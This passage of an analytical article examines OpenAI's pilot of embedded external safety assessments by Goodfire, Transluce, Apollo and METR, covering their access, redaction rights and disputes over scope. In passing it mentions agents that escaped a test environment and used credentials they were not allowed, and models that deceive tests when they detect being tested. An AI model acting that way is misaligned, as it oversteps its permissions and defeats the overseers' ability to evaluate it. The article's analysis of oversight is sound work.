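Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an audit, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz thought it looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he was glad the company was getting more help with interpretability. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. If so, Goodfire cares about remaining a separate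 company. But the work can be valuable for safety even if the public learns little from it about how OpenAI behaves.

Transluce published the clearest terms. Its staff will work on site and can read the full reasoning of the models they study, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI must approve each member of the team beforehand and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

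Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Nobody else outside OpenAI can check its internal-only models, and Transluce can't publish any results about them, even if it finds that one deceives its users more often than the released models do.

Transluce is to give the Safety and Security Committee the complete report, without redactions. This gives the committee a source of information other than the managers it is supposed to check. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This arrangement may do more to improve oversight of OpenAI than anything else in the four agreements, if the committee's members read the report and are prepared to act on it.

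Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule that bars it from publishing claims it has only heard in conversation. If an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo has to establish this independently, perhaps from the system's logs, or get OpenAI to confirm it formally before publishing it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

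That rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes and gives the company a reason to confirm true claims, because a refusal would look bad in the report. Apollo has a similar safeguard for redactions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but can't object to a finding just because it's unfavorable.

### Does the pilot meet the pledge?

Transluce, one of the participants, wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz thought the pilot as a whole wasn't what Altman had promised, but that people should still be happy OpenAI had chosen credible partners for valuable work when nobody was forcing it to. OpenAI had presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments to the US government, and hadn't mentioned Altman's September pledge. Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating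 from the stronger promise, though he hoped he was wrong.

Korbak more bluntly called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", and argued that embedded auditing works only if the auditors have an employee's access and aren't limited to a specific task. He had recently lost his job at OpenAI, so he is not a neutral source. But he had spent part of the summer working with outside evaluators from the company's side, and would know what they tend to need.

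The restrictions on talking to staff show how much the pilot differs from ordinary employment. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with people whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. An employee with a safety concern would therefore have to raise it with the company's knowledge, which may be enough to stop some people from raising it, especially after the dismissals a few weeks earlier.

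Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, responded to the criticism by saying that the company was giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI also told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

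Those are reasonable points about a first attempt. Letting outsiders look at unreleased models and security arrangements is risky for a company, and starting with a narrow scope is one way to limit the risk. The same points are a weaker defense of Altman, who made his promise in September without any of these qualifications.

GovAI's recommendations are a fairer standard than a phrase in a social media post. The Transluce agreement does well on escalation. The pilots fall short on duration because they last six weeks or four months rather than running continuously, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027. The four tasks cover alignment and some of OpenAI's monitoring, but none is mainly about the third subject on GovAI's list, the security controls and permissions that limit what agents can do inside the company. That omission is notable after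 the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents got out of a test environment and used credentials they weren't supposed to have.

By December, Apollo was complaining that even the agreed scope had shrunk. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo had already said the pilot's terms didn't meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent it from reaching any definite result.

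*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterization. The two sides may have been talking about different stages, since OpenAI had divided the assessment in two and had described in detail only the access for the first stage. But Meinke referred to the full scope, and someone running the project would presumably not confuse it with the first stage.

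If Meinke is right, the loss is large. With access to one part of one model's training, Apollo could partly answer whether training encourages subversion, but could say very little about its other three questions. If Apollo then found no sign of subversion, readers could easily take that as a verdict on all of OpenAI's work, though it would apply to only a small part.

The dispute became public less than three weeks after the pilot did. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and that right was meant for situations like this. Without it, readers might have learned about the narrower scope only from the final report, or not at all.

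### How a fellow's position compares with an assessor's

The assessments take about as much labor as a small fellowship. Six people working for four months put in about 104 person-weeks, and five fellows working 21 weeks each put in 105. The two groups differ far more in what they can see and in the rules they work under.

| | Safety fellow | Embedded assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Open models and OpenAI's public ones | Some unreleased models as well, and for Apollo and METR, checkpoints |
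| Models' reasoning | Full text only for open models | Full text, at least for Transluce |
| Company records | None | Selected tests, training data or monitoring records |
| People at OpenAI | Mentors | Varies; approved staff for Apollo, who can request others |
| Choice of subject | Broad areas, probably narrowed with a mentor | A scope negotiated with OpenAI |
| More access | No stated way to ask | Transluce can ask and will publish the answers |
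| Publication | OpenAI requires an output but hasn't published its rules on review | Reports with redactions; for Transluce, nothing on internal-only models |
| Disputes | No stated procedure | Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Pay | About $3,850 a week from OpenAI | None for Transluce; not known for the others |

Assessors can see much more than fellows, but fellows may have a wider choice of subject. METR can follow whatever it finds in one training run, but it can't switch to a more interesting run during the first phase. A fellow whose first idea fails could probably switch to another if a mentor agreed, and the seven priority areas offer many options.

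Assessors have more access than fellows, but fellows who work with open models can often publish more of their evidence. An assessor's most important evidence will often be confidential, so readers will have to trust a conclusion without seeing everything behind it. Work on open models should contain little for OpenAI to redact, and a fellow can publish the model, code and data so that anyone who doubts the result can repeat the experiment.

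Fellows are in a weaker position than Apollo or Transluce if OpenAI dislikes a result. Those two negotiated their rights as organizations and made them public, so they can point to the agreed terms if OpenAI oversteps them. OpenAI would also damage its own reputation by attacking theirs. An individual fellow, perhaps hoping for a job at the company, has much less bargaining power and no published terms to appeal to. OpenAI could easily fix part of this by publishing the fellows' contract.

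Giving fellows the same access as the assessors would be harder. Transluce's staff work on site, on equipment OpenAI provides, after the company has approved each of them. Fellows can work from home, and many would be new to the field, so OpenAI has good reasons not to give all of them its unreleased models. Still, the pilot shows that OpenAI can arrange limited access for outsiders, so a later fellowship could offer access under the same conditions to a few fellows whose projects need it.

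The payment terms differ because Transluce is judging OpenAI's own tests, and a fee from OpenAI would give readers grounds to doubt a favorable verdict. OpenAI covers compute, equipment and workspace, so its support for the pilot is hard to add to a total of its earlier grants. It doesn't cover the evaluators' salaries, and a nonprofit can't do many such assessments without other donors. A stipend raises less doubt about the work of a fellow developing a general method on open models, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of OpenAI.

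The two kinds of work could also help each other. If Transluce found that one of OpenAI's tests misses deception whenever a model detects signs that it is being tested, a fellow could try to build a better test using open models. This year's fellows will probably finish too early for that, because the fellowship ends on 5 February. The six weeks starting in early December end in mid-January, and OpenAI then has the right to see the report before it comes out.
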